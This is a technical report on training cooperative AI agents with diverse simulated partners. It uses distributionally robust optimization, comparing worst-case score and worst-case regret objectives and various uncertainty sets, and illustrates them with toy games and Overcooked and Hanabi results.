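# Partner diversity as distributional robustness in training cooperative AI agents

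## Why agents trained to cooperate fail with unfamiliar partners

Partner diversity means training a cooperative AI agent with many different simulated partners so that it can later work with people and programs it has never met. The agent and its partner share a goal and succeed or fail together. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives the example of a surgical robot that has to assist surgeons with very different habits and levels of expertise. The robot can't train with every future surgeon, so simulated partners stand in for them. The designer must then choose which partners to simulate and how much weight to give each one. One way to set those weights is distributionally robust optimization, a family of methods from operations research and statistics for making decisions when the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

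The ego agent is the agent in training, and its policy π is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Its partner σ can be a human or a program, and U(π,σ) is the team's expected total reward when π plays with σ.

### Self-play and conventions

Most cooperative agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and shift toward those that earn more reward. An agent learning a two-player game needs a partner, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. Researchers call this self-play. It produced superhuman programs in chess, Go and poker, where players don't have to cooperate with their opponents.

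*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why success in competitive games does not carry over to cooperation. When one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes. In the paper's competitive example, the agent plans for a score of 3 but gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative example, the agent tries for an outcome worth 8 that needs the human's help, but the human errs and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

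Even a partner who makes no mistakes can cause coordination to fail by following a different convention. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) adopt the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it. In self-play, both players are the same program and change together, so nothing in training penalizes an arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn through self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

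*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pick the same lever from among nine of them, or 0.9 if they both pick the tenth. The nine are indistinguishable, so strangers who choose among them at random match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out. Self-play agents never settle on it. They learn in training to agree on one of the nine and score the full point, but they fail almost completely when paired with an agent from another training run.

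Researchers measure this kind of failure with cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately, usually by the same method from different random starting points. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The scores from all pairings fill a square table. The average along the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of the remaining cells is the cross-play score. The gap between the two indicates whether separately trained agents are compatible.

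Agents trained to cooperate can score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. Hu and colleagues measured this difference in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partner, but 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted a certain color to mean that the other should discard its first card, but the other took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

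### The wrong pot

The standard test of cooperation with people is Overcooked, a commercial video game that Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The five kitchen layouts require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, for instance, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other, while in Forced Coordination neither can serve a dish without the other. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that use the game to study cooperation with new partners.

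In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, which has two pots, Carroll and colleagues noticed that their self-play agents used only the top pot, whereas people used both. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited in vain for that person to deliver a soup from the top one. This is probably because once both copies of the agent favor the top pot, games in which the bottom pot matters stop occurring in training, so the agent gets no practice at them. Its self-play score does not suffer, so the designer gets no warning. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, the agents stuck to one direction of travel and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

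Carroll and colleagues offer these stories as speculation, but they also ran a controlled comparison with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five layouts with one of three kinds of agent. The first had trained in self-play, and the second came from a population of three agents that had trained together. For the third, the researchers recorded people playing with people, fitted a program to imitate their moves, and trained the agent toward a best response to that program, meaning the policy that earns the highest possible score with a given partner. This human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01) was statistically significant.

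The result against self-play is fragile. Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games from the data, some because they were broken or cut short, and others because the participant was plainly not trying to cook but getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. When the uncooperative games are restored, the advantage over self-play weakens to p = .06, although the advantage over the population holds. The differences were also smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the agents' habits and adjusted, for example by stepping out of the one path an agent would take to the serving counter.

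Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from clashing conventions. An agent may have a good plan and still fail because its partner's slightly different timing leads to a situation that never came up in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by collecting situations from games between separately trained agents and using them as starting points for more self-play. No agent trained with a different agent, so the separate runs had no opportunity to agree on a convention. If clashing conventions were the main problem, cross-play scores should have stayed low.

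| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores rose sharply instead, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the gap in Overcooked. This weakens the common inference, also made by Fukushima and Puphal, that agents rely on a convention if their score drops with a new partner. Conventions may still contribute to the gaps of 71 and 44 points that remain in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the misread hints in Hanabi are strong evidence of them. The dispute matters less to a designer who wants to train with varied partners, because other partners bring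 both their own conventions and unfamiliar situations.

In the Asymmetric Advantages row, cross-play equals self-play, even though people found the agent waiting at the wrong pot in that layout. Perhaps separately trained agents all pick up the same habit, in which case pairing them with one another cannot expose it. This is only a plausible reading, because the two research groups trained their agents differently, and such details matter. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, found a large gap even in Cramped Room, with 253 points in self-play and 187 in cross-play. In any case, a small gap is weak evidence that an agent will work well with people.

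### Training with a population

There are two research traditions on this problem. One, zero-shot coordination, goes back to Hu and colleagues, who consider agents that must work together even though their designers never conferred, such as self-driving cars from different manufacturers. The agents meet once, with no time to learn about each other, but each can assume that the other was also designed to work with strangers.

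Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem than zero-shot coordination and makes fewer assumptions about the partner. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand or control them, but shares a common objective with them. Teammates may also have private aims, and the agent may study its teammates during the task. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which everyone receives the same reward. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the question to language models, which can talk to one another but have agreed on nothing in advance.

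Both traditions rely heavily on a two-stage method in which the designer first builds a population of partners, then trains the ego agent as a best response to the whole population. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) give a particularly clear version, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train 32 agents in self-play from different random starting points, hoping the agents will arrive at different conventions. They also keep three snapshots of each agent, taken before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end, so that the population includes beginners as well as experts. Then they freeze these partners and train the ego agent with partners drawn uniformly at random from the population.

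Freezing the partners forces the ego agent to adjust to them, because they cannot adjust to it. Strouse and colleagues point out that agents that learn together for a common reward tend to end up playing alike. This may be why Carroll and colleagues' population of three showed failures similar to those of self-play. Agents trained independently can also end up alike. *PopGen* (2026) reports a run of a task with four possible meeting points in which all four separately trained agents settled on the same point.

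Zhang and colleagues write the goal of the second stage as an expectation, which is to say an average. A partner mix β assigns a probability to each partner in the population, and the average score under that mix is

U(π,β) = Σ β(σ) · U(π,σ), summed over all partners σ.

When all the weights β(σ) are equal, the ego agent learns the policy with the highest unweighted average. That policy can still produce very poor results for particular people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a Fictitious Co-Play agent in a kitchen that serves tomato soup as well as onion soup. Its human partner prefers tomatoes and fetches only those, but the agent ignores this and adds onions, which produces a mixed soup that doesn't match any order.

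### The worst mix in a set

Distributionally robust optimization means choosing the decision that does best under the worst probability distribution in a stated set. Here the distributions are partner mixes, and the set, called the uncertainty set and written B below, contains the mixes against which the designer wants protection. The objective is

max over π of [ min over β in B of U(π,β) ].

The inner minimum is a policy's lowest score across the mixes in B, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose lowest score is highest. Villin and colleagues train agents on an objective of this form. If B contains only one mix, the formula reduces to the ordinary average under that mix. Equal-weight training is the special case in which B contains only the equal-weight mix, so the designer does not guard against any other mix.

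A game small enough to work out by hand illustrates the problem. The ego agent chooses LEFT, RIGHT or ALONE. Its partner is either a left-type or a right-type, and each type always follows its own convention. ALONE means doing the job without relying on the partner, which is slower but works with anybody.

| Ego agent's choice | Score with a left-type partner | Score with a right-type partner |
|---|---|---|
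| LEFT | 10 | 0 |
| RIGHT | 0 | 10 |
| ALONE | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the designer's best guess, the nominal mix, is that 90% of partners are left-types and 10% are right-types. LEFT then averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, but scores 0 with one partner in ten. ALONE scores 6 every time. A designer who trusts the guess and cares about the average will choose LEFT. One who doubts the guess, or who cannot accept complete failure with a tenth of all partners, has a reason to choose ALONE, even though its average under the nominal mix is 3 points lower.

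Even with a large population of training partners, developers must choose how to weight them. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, warn that an agent trained to maximize its average reward across partners may exploit those who are easy to work with, because they bring the most reward, and neglect difficult ones. Villin and colleagues similarly object that equal weights optimize performance only for that one distribution of partners. These objections leave open what protection a varied population gives when training weights its members equally.

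## The worst-case objective: lowest score or largest regret

Training with equal weights prepares the ego agent for only one mix of partners. To prepare it for every mix, a designer can try to maximize the worst-case score or minimize the worst-case regret. Regret, written R(π,σ), is the best response's score with partner σ minus the score of the ego agent's policy π with that partner. The two objectives often lead to the same policy, but they lead to different ones when some partners allow much higher scores than others.

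### Partners as environments

If a partner's policy never changes, the ego agent can treat the partner as part of its environment. Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware agent this way, counting the moves of a program that imitated people as part of the kitchen's dynamics. This left an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

Villin and colleagues write this step as a formula. Let P(s′ | s,a,b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the ego agent takes action a and the partner takes action b. Let σ(b | h) be the probability that partner σ takes action b after history h, meaning everything the partner has observed and done so far. The ego agent then faces the transition probabilities

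P_σ(s′ | s,a) = Σ σ(b | h) · P(s′ | s,a,b), summed over the partner's actions b.

For example, if a partner steps aside 70% of the time when two cooks meet in a corridor, then for the ego agent the corridor clears with probability 0.7. Rewards are likewise averaged over the partner's possible moves. Because the partner's next move can depend on the history h, the new problem's state includes h.

Each partner in the population is therefore equivalent to a separate environment, so an agent that doesn't know its partner doesn't know its environment. Ribeiro and colleagues used this equivalence in earlier work on ad hoc teamwork, which *RecBayes* (2025) describes. They modeled each team-task pair as a separate single-agent problem, and their agent updated the probability of each problem as the game went on. The ego agent's policy π can also depend on everything it has observed, so it can change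 its behavior once a partner's habits become clear.

Researchers can therefore borrow rules for acting in unknown environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) matches three such rules to older ideas in decision theory. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives every environment the same probability, Wald's rule chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome, and Savage's rule minimizes the worst-case regret. Training with a population of partners and weighting them equally follows Laplace's rule.

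### The best guaranteed score

Let Δ stand for the set of all mixes over a finite population. Villin and colleagues' maximin-score game is the earlier worst-mix objective with Δ as the uncertainty set:

max over π of [ min over β in Δ of U(π,β) ].

Δ is the largest uncertainty set that the population allows, so the designer assumes nothing about which partners are common. An imagined adversary picks β to minimize the team's score.

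An adversary who already knows π can minimize the agent's score with a single partner. U(π,β) is a weighted average of the scores with the individual partners, so it can't be lower than the score with the worst partner, and it equals that score when all the weight is on that partner. Protecting the agent against every mix of partners is therefore the same as protecting it against each partner in the population.

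In the game with LEFT, RIGHT and ALONE, the worst-case score is 0 for LEFT, 0 for RIGHT and 6 for ALONE. ALONE is optimal, because choosing among the three at random cannot raise the worst case above 6. If the ego agent plays LEFT with probability p, RIGHT with probability q and ALONE otherwise, it averages 6 + 4p − 6q with left-types and 6 − 6p + 4q with right-types. The midpoint of these two scores is 6 − (p + q), so at least one of them is below 6 unless p and q are both zero, which means always playing ALONE.

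The team still ends up with 6 if the adversary has to announce the mix of partners first. This matters because real partners don't select themselves in response to the agent's policy, so an adversary that moves second may seem too powerful. If a share r of partners are right-types, LEFT averages 10(1 − r), RIGHT averages 10r and ALONE scores 6, and the designer picks whichever is largest. The adversary can hold that score down to 6, but no lower, by setting r anywhere between 40% and 60%. If it announced a single type, the designer would match it and score 10.

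Game theorists express this by saying that the game has a value, here 6. Villin and colleagues prove that the maximin-score game has one by adapting a result about unknown environments from Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. The proof starts from deterministic policies, which are complete plans that prescribe one action for every possible history. If observations, actions and time steps are all finite in number, so are the plans, although there may be astronomically many. An agent that randomizes at each step behaves exactly like one that draws a plan d at the start, with some probability φ(d), and then sticks to it. Its average score is therefore

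U(π,β) = Σ φ(d) · β(σ) · U(d,σ), summed over all plans d and partners σ.

This expression is linear in φ when β stays the same, and linear in β when φ stays the same. It is the expected payoff in a table with one row per plan and one column per partner. The classical minimax theorem covers all such tables, and it gives

max over π of [ min over β of U(π,β) ] = min over β of [ max over π of U(π,β) ].

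A policy that solves the game averages at least the game's value under every mix of partners. There is also a least favorable mix under which no policy averages more than that value, so no policy can guarantee more.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that finding the least favorable mix and then training on it in the usual way can fail. With 40% right-types, LEFT averages 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as ALONE, so ordinary training could end with either, even though LEFT scores 0 with every right-type.

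The designer may also need to randomize. If ALONE scored 4 instead of 6, the best policy would be a coin toss between LEFT and RIGHT, which averages 5 with either type. A designer restricted to deterministic policies could guarantee only 4, but an adversary who moved first could not hold that designer below 5. Because these two scores differ, the restricted game has no value, and Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that this is generally true of games restricted in this way.

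The proof needs several conditions, and some of them are demanding:

- The population and the length of the game must be finite. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to uncountable families of mixes.
- Each partner's policy must stay the same whatever policy the designer chooses. A partner may still learn during a game, because its memory is part of the history h. A person who gradually changes habits over weeks of working with the agent doesn't fit, unless the designer treats those weeks as one long game.
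- The ego agent must fill only one place on the team. Villin and colleagues also consider teams with several copies of it. If two copies each toss their own coin between two conventions, they match only half the time, whereas two copies that follow one randomly drawn plan always match. The score is then no longer linear in φ. In training, Villin and colleagues work around this by treating the other copies as older, frozen versions of the agent.

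The theorem also does not ensure that training will find a policy with the guarantee, only that one exists. It applies to policies, while training adjusts the weights of a neural network. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behavior, so the linearity does not carry over to the weights. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to earlier work on unknown environments, whose guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium.

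### Partners with whom nothing helps

Now add a third partner with whom every choice scores 1, perhaps someone who has walked away from the task.

| Ego agent's choice | Left-type | Right-type | Third partner | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| RIGHT | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss between LEFT and RIGHT | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ALONE | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

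ALONE beats the coin toss with both of the original types and ties with the third partner, yet the two policies have the same worst-case score. Every other policy that averages at least 1 with both left-types and right-types also has that worst-case score. If the third partner's score were 0 instead of 1, even LEFT and RIGHT would tie with ALONE on worst-case score. This objective also hurts training, because an adversary who puts all the weight on the third partner leaves the ego agent with nothing to learn.

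Dennis and colleagues show that when an adversary program generates the environments and is rewarded for the agent's low scores, it builds mazes whose goal nobody can reach.

A partner is degenerate if every policy earns the same score with it. Villin and colleagues assume that the population contains no such partners, which they consider realistic for most cooperative tasks. This assumption still allows partners who are almost degenerate. Suppose LEFT scores 1.1 with the third partner, while the other choices still score 1. The maximin policy then plays LEFT about 89% of the time and RIGHT about 11%. It averages 8.9 with left-types, but only 1.09 with right-types and with the third partner. Compared with ALONE, it scores almost 5 points less with right-types and only 0.09 more with the third partner.

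Regret avoids this by measuring each score against what was possible with that partner. The average regret under a mix is

L(π,β) = Σ β(σ) · R(π,σ), summed over all partners σ,

and the minimax-regret game is

min over π of [ max over β in Δ of L(π,β) ].

The best response's score with a given partner does not depend on π, so regret with that partner is a constant minus π's score. L is therefore linear like U, and the same proof shows that this game has a value. An adversary who knows π again needs only one partner. Every policy matches the best response with a degenerate partner, so regret there is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that partner. ALONE is the single best choice, with a largest regret of 4, and it remains the best choice in the version where LEFT scores 1.1 with the third partner.

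With a single known mix of partners, the policy with the highest average score also has the lowest average regret, as Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROTATE*. In the worst case, maximizing the lowest score and minimizing the largest regret can favor different policies, but only if some partners allow a higher best-response score than others. The original left-types and right-types all allow the same best-response score.

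Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds with every partner with whom success is possible, provided such a policy exists. The proof requires the gap between success and failure scores to be wider than the spread within either group. Suppose successes score between 8 and 10 points and failures between 0 and 2. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a worst-case regret of at most 2, while one that fails where it could have succeeded has a worst-case regret of at least 6.

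A limit on regret also gives a limit on scores. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) uses this in games where one team must capture a flag whose location only the opposing team knows. A strategy with low worst-case regret has a guaranteed minimum performance under every probability distribution over the possible locations. Similarly, with any partner, the ego agent never falls short of the best response by more than the game's value. ALONE thus scores at least 10 − 4 = 6 with left-types and right-types. For the third partner, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1 − 4 = −3, which offers no protection.

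The choice between the objectives depends partly on what counts as a disaster. Villin and colleagues, who train agents on both, favor the maximin score when the team must never perform below a certain level, as in surgery. If no other robot could have done better with a particular surgeon, the robot's regret is zero, but the patient may still be harmed.

### Regret that no policy can remove

To calculate regret, the designer needs a best response to every partner. Villin and colleagues estimate each one with a separate training run of 10 million steps, a quarter of what they allow for the ego agent. Dennis and colleagues instead train a second agent alongside the first and use the difference between their scores, which underestimates regret if the second agent is weak. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic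 Environment Generation* (2026).

Underestimating the best possible score with one partner type can undo the protection. If the training run for right-types finds a policy that scores only 7, although 10 is possible, ALONE appears to have a regret of 1 with right-types and 4 with left-types. Minimizing the larger apparent regret then favors left-types and selects a policy that plays LEFT 30% of the time and ALONE otherwise. This policy's worst-case regret appears to be 2.8, but its true regret with right-types is 5.8, which is worse than ALONE's 4.

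Even with exact values, some regret can be irreducible, meaning that no policy can remove it. No policy has a lower worst-case regret than ALONE's 4, because left-types and right-types call for opposite actions and the ego agent must act before it can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues give a simpler example in which two agents must each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they choose different ones. If some partners always fetch the first object and others always fetch the second, every policy has positive regret with at least one kind of partner. In a longer game, an agent can reduce its losses by working out which partner it has, but it must still make its opening moves without knowing.

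*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how irreducible regret can stop learning. An adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing situations in which the agent can't improve and neglects those in which it can. In one experiment, the agent pulls one of 64 levers, gaining 1 point for the correct lever and losing 1 for any other. Sometimes the agent can see which lever is correct. When it can't, the points are ten times as large. Guessing at random then leaves a regret of about 19.7, and no policy has a lower worst case. Ignoring a visible answer leaves a regret of at most 2, so the adversary keeps hiding the answer.

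Beukman and colleagues gave a standard regret-based method the exact regret values, and it trained the agent almost entirely on cases where the correct lever was hidden. In those cases the agent found the lever about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate. It also failed when the correct lever was visible, because it had hardly ever practiced that case. Its policy still satisfied the minimax-regret objective, which requires only that the largest regret be as low as possible.

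The same can happen with partners. Suppose the population of left-types and right-types also includes a partner who announces its identity at the start. The ego agent scores 3 with this partner if it responds properly and 0 if it doesn't, so its regret is at most 3, less than the unavoidable 4. An agent that never learns the proper response therefore has the same worst-case regret as one that does, and an adversary that seeks the largest regret gains nothing by including this partner in training.

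Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to solve a series of games. In terms of partners, the designer first finds a minimax-regret policy and notes which partners the adversary used. The designer then fixes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise with those partners, and changes its behavior in other situations to minimize the worst-case regret over the remaining partners. The process repeats until no partners remain. Beukman and colleagues prove that it preserves the original regret limit and that no stage raises the worst-case regret among the partners still to come. In the lever experiment, their agent chose correctly every time the answer was visible.

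The method requires knowing which histories can arise in which environments, which is easy in a lever game but hard with people. Beukman and colleagues also built their tests to contain irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, either because one policy could do well everywhere or because rough estimates of regret hid the problem. Partner populations seem more prone to stagnation, since a varied population should contain clashing conventions.

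Training on the lowest-scoring tasks instead does not solve the problem. Beukman and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots on a mixture of ordinary tasks and tasks that required an action the robot had no way of knowing. On the ordinary task, a four-legged robot averaged −50 when trained on its highest-regret tasks, −49 when trained on its lowest-scoring tasks, and 257 when trained with their own method.

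Another proposal is to favor environments in which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Monette and colleagues build on a measure called learnability, which for tasks that end in success or failure equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is zero for partners with whom the agent always fails or always succeeds. But in the task with two objects, an agent that chooses by coin toss succeeds half the time with each partner, so learnability is at its maximum of 0.25 even though the agent can't lower its worst-case regret.

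### Regret against the best policy for a mix

Irreducible regret arises because the comparison is with an oracle that knows the partner. A less demanding comparison is with the best policy for someone who knows the mix but not the individual partner:

M(π,β) = [ max over π′ of U(π′,β) ] − U(π,β).

Kleine Buening and colleagues call L the Bayesian regret and M the Bayes-optimal regret. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) explains that the corresponding terms in operations research are ex post and ex ante regret.

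L and M differ by an amount that does not depend on the ego agent. Under the nominal mix of 90% left-types and 10% right-types, an oracle that knows the partner always scores 10, while the best policy for the mix is LEFT, which averages 9. ALONE scores 6, so L is 4 and M is 3. The remaining 1 point is lost because the agent doesn't know its partner, and even the best policy for the mix loses it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves this decomposition for environments that the agent can only partly observe, and calls the remainder irreducible regret.

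Over the set of all mixes, L and M have the same maximum for any given policy. The best achievable score under a mix is the maximum of many linear functions of β, so it is convex, meaning its graph is flat or curves upward. M is this score minus U(π,β), which is linear in β, so M is convex too. A convex function over all mixes reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, where the mix contains only one partner. L is linear, so it also reaches its maximum at a corner. At the corners, knowing the mix is the same as knowing the partner, so L and M are equal. A designer who guards against every mix will therefore choose the same policies under either definition.

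However, only L gives a game with a value, because M depends on who moves first. M is zero if the adversary has to announce the mix first, since the designer can then play the best policy for it, but the worst-case M in the small game is at least 4 if the designer moves first.

The definitions can lead to different policies when the uncertainty set is smaller, because its corners may no longer be single partners. Suppose the designer is confident that right-types make up between 30% and 50% of partners. ALONE minimizes the worst-case L, which is 4 for every mix in this range. Using LEFT or RIGHT at all would raise L above 4 when half the partners are right-types. A coin toss between LEFT and ALONE minimizes the worst-case M. With 30% right-types, the best policy averages 7 and the coin toss averages 6.5. With 50%, the best policy averages 6 and the coin toss averages 5.5. The coin toss therefore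 has a worst-case M of 0.5, compared with 1 for either LEFT or ALONE. But right-types average only 3 points with the coin toss, half of what they get with ALONE. A designer who wants to protect individual partners, as well as average performance under uncertain mixes, has reason to prefer L.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also favor bolder decisions than maximizing the worst-case score does. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, illustrate this with a newsvendor who buys newspapers for 0.10 each, sells them for 2 and is unsure of demand. The best order for the estimated demand is about 117 newspapers. Maximizing the worst-case profit reduces the order to 112, while minimizing the worst-case regret raises it to 125, because an unsold newspaper costs far less than a missed sale. The larger order lowers the worst-case regret from 8.79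 to 3.07, while the worst-case profit falls only from 167.57 to 166.55. When newspapers are expensive to buy, minimizing regret can call for a smaller order instead.

Similar evidence comes from training language models, where the uncertainty is in a learned estimate of what people prefer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training methods by their peak score on a separate measure of quality. Guarding against the worst-case score reached 0.79, and guarding against the worst-case regret reached 1.43. Two standard methods with neither protection reached 1.20 and 1.27, so guarding against the worst-case score was too cautious to be useful there. An uncertain partner mix is a different problem, so this comparison does not settle which objective suits it.

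M is usually the harder of the two regrets to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that finding its worst case can be computationally intractable even for simple piecewise-linear losses, for which the worst-case score and the worst-case L remain manageable. With a finite partner population, if the uncertainty set has finitely many corners, the designer only has to check those, by convexity. But each corner is a different mix of partners with its own best policy, and finding that policy takes another training run.

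## Uncertainty sets: which partners the agent is protected against

Guarding against every possible mix of partners can make an agent more cautious than its designer wants. In the game with LEFT, RIGHT and ALONE, this caution lowers the agent's average score by 3 points if only one partner in ten is a right-type. A smaller uncertainty set lets the designer act on a belief about partners without relying on it completely.

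The designer chooses the support and the radius separately. The support is the set of partners the designer considers possible, and the radius limits how far their proportions may drift from the nominal mix. A large radius helps if right-types turn out to be more common than expected, but it usually doesn't help if the designer never thought of them.

### How far the proportions may drift

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the commonly used sets, which it calls ambiguity sets. The largest is Δ, the set of all mixes, which Villin and colleagues use. The other sets surround a nominal mix β₀. The agent's average performance under β₀ is U(π,β₀).

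Contamination suits a designer who thinks that the nominal mix describes most partners but not all of them. The set contains every mix of the form

(1 − ρ) · β₀ + ρ · ν,

where ν can be any mix. With ρ = 0.2, four fifths of partners match the designer's guess and the remaining fifth can be anybody in the support. The adversary fills that fifth with the partner who gives the agent its lowest score, so the worst case is

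(1 − ρ) · U(π,β₀) + ρ · (lowest score with any partner).

Contamination thus keeps each partner's weight at or above 1 − ρ times its nominal weight. Conditional value at risk instead caps the weight β(σ) at β₀(σ)/α, for some α between 0 and 1. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the same cap to stop a few training examples from dominating. The adversary raises the worst partners to their caps, one after another, until the weights add up to 1. The result is the agent's average score with the worst fraction α of partners (the worst quarter when α = 0.25).

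The chi-squared set limits the total relative change in the weights:

Σ β₀(σ) · (β(σ)/β₀(σ) − 1)² ≤ ρ, summed over all partners σ.

Kuhn and colleagues give a formula that shows what this does to the score. Take any quantity that varies across partners, and square the change in its average between two mixes. Divided by the quantity's variance under the nominal mix, this can't exceed the chi-squared divergence. The agent's average score therefore can't fall by more than √ρ times s, the standard deviation of its scores across partners, and the worst case is

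U(π,β₀) − √ρ · s.

To reach this limit, the adversary multiplies each partner's weight by 1 − √ρ · (U(π,σ) − U(π,β₀))/s, which shifts weight from partners with above-average scores to those with below-average scores. If ρ is so large that this factor would be negative for some partner, the adversary can't reach the limit, because weights can't go below zero, and the true worst case is milder. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) has the corresponding result for training losses, which is also exact only if the losses vary enough. That paper and Levy and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the divergence, so a radius of 1 in this report corresponds to a radius of ½ in theirs.

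Total variation limits how much weight the adversary can move between partners. With radius ρ, the adversary can move a share ρ of the total weight from the highest-scoring partners to the lowest-scoring one.

In the small game, LEFT and ALONE have the same average payoff when 40% of partners are right-types, so ALONE becomes the better choice once the uncertainty set includes larger shares of right-types.

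| Set | Largest share of right-types, from a nominal 10% | Size that reaches 40% from a nominal 10% | Size that reaches 40% from a nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.1 + 0.9ρ | ρ = 1/3 | ρ = 0.39 |
| Conditional value at risk | 0.1/α | α = 0.25 | α = 0.025 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 + 0.3√ρ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 15.4 |
| Total variation | 0.1 + ρ | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.39 |

The worst-case formulas give the same thresholds. Under the nominal mix of 10% right-types, LEFT's score has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so its chi-squared worst case is 9 − 3√ρ, which equals 6 at ρ = 1. LEFT also averages 6 with its worst quarter of partners, made up of the 10% who are right-types and another 15% who are left-types. Using the average regret L instead of the score changes nothing here, because both types allow the same best-response score.

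With only two types, the mixes lie along a line and every set is an interval on it. Only the upper end of the interval matters for LEFT, so the sizes in the third column express the same amount of drift in different units. The last column shows that the conversion between them depends on the nominal mix. If the designer believes that right-types are ten times rarer, contamination only has to grow from 0.33 to 0.39 to reach the same 40%, but conditional value at risk must shrink from the worst quarter of partners to the worst fortieth. Contamination therefore suits a designer who fears that some partners come from a source nobody has sampled, while a ceiling suits one who trusts the list of partners and expects the estimated shares to be off by no more than some factor.

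Data can help to set the radius. Suppose a designer has watched ten partners and one was a right-type. If right-types made up 40% of partners, the share at which ALONE becomes the better choice, a sample of ten would include at most one of them about 5% of the time, so a 95% confidence level only just rules out that share. The corresponding probability for at most two right-types among twenty partners is 0.4%. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that a conventional confidence level has no particular connection to good performance. They prefer to try a range of radii and compare how much average performance each one gives up with how much robustness it gains. Sampling error is also only one reason for doubt, since watching twenty partners in one hospital tells a designer little about the mix in another.

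### Why the sets disagree when there are more types

Consider a population with three types and an agent that has to choose between two plans. Both plans average 9.5 under the nominal mix.

| Partner type | Nominal share | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 50% | 10 | 12 |
| Beginners | 45% | 10 | 7 |
| Partners with a rare convention | 5% | 0 | 7 |

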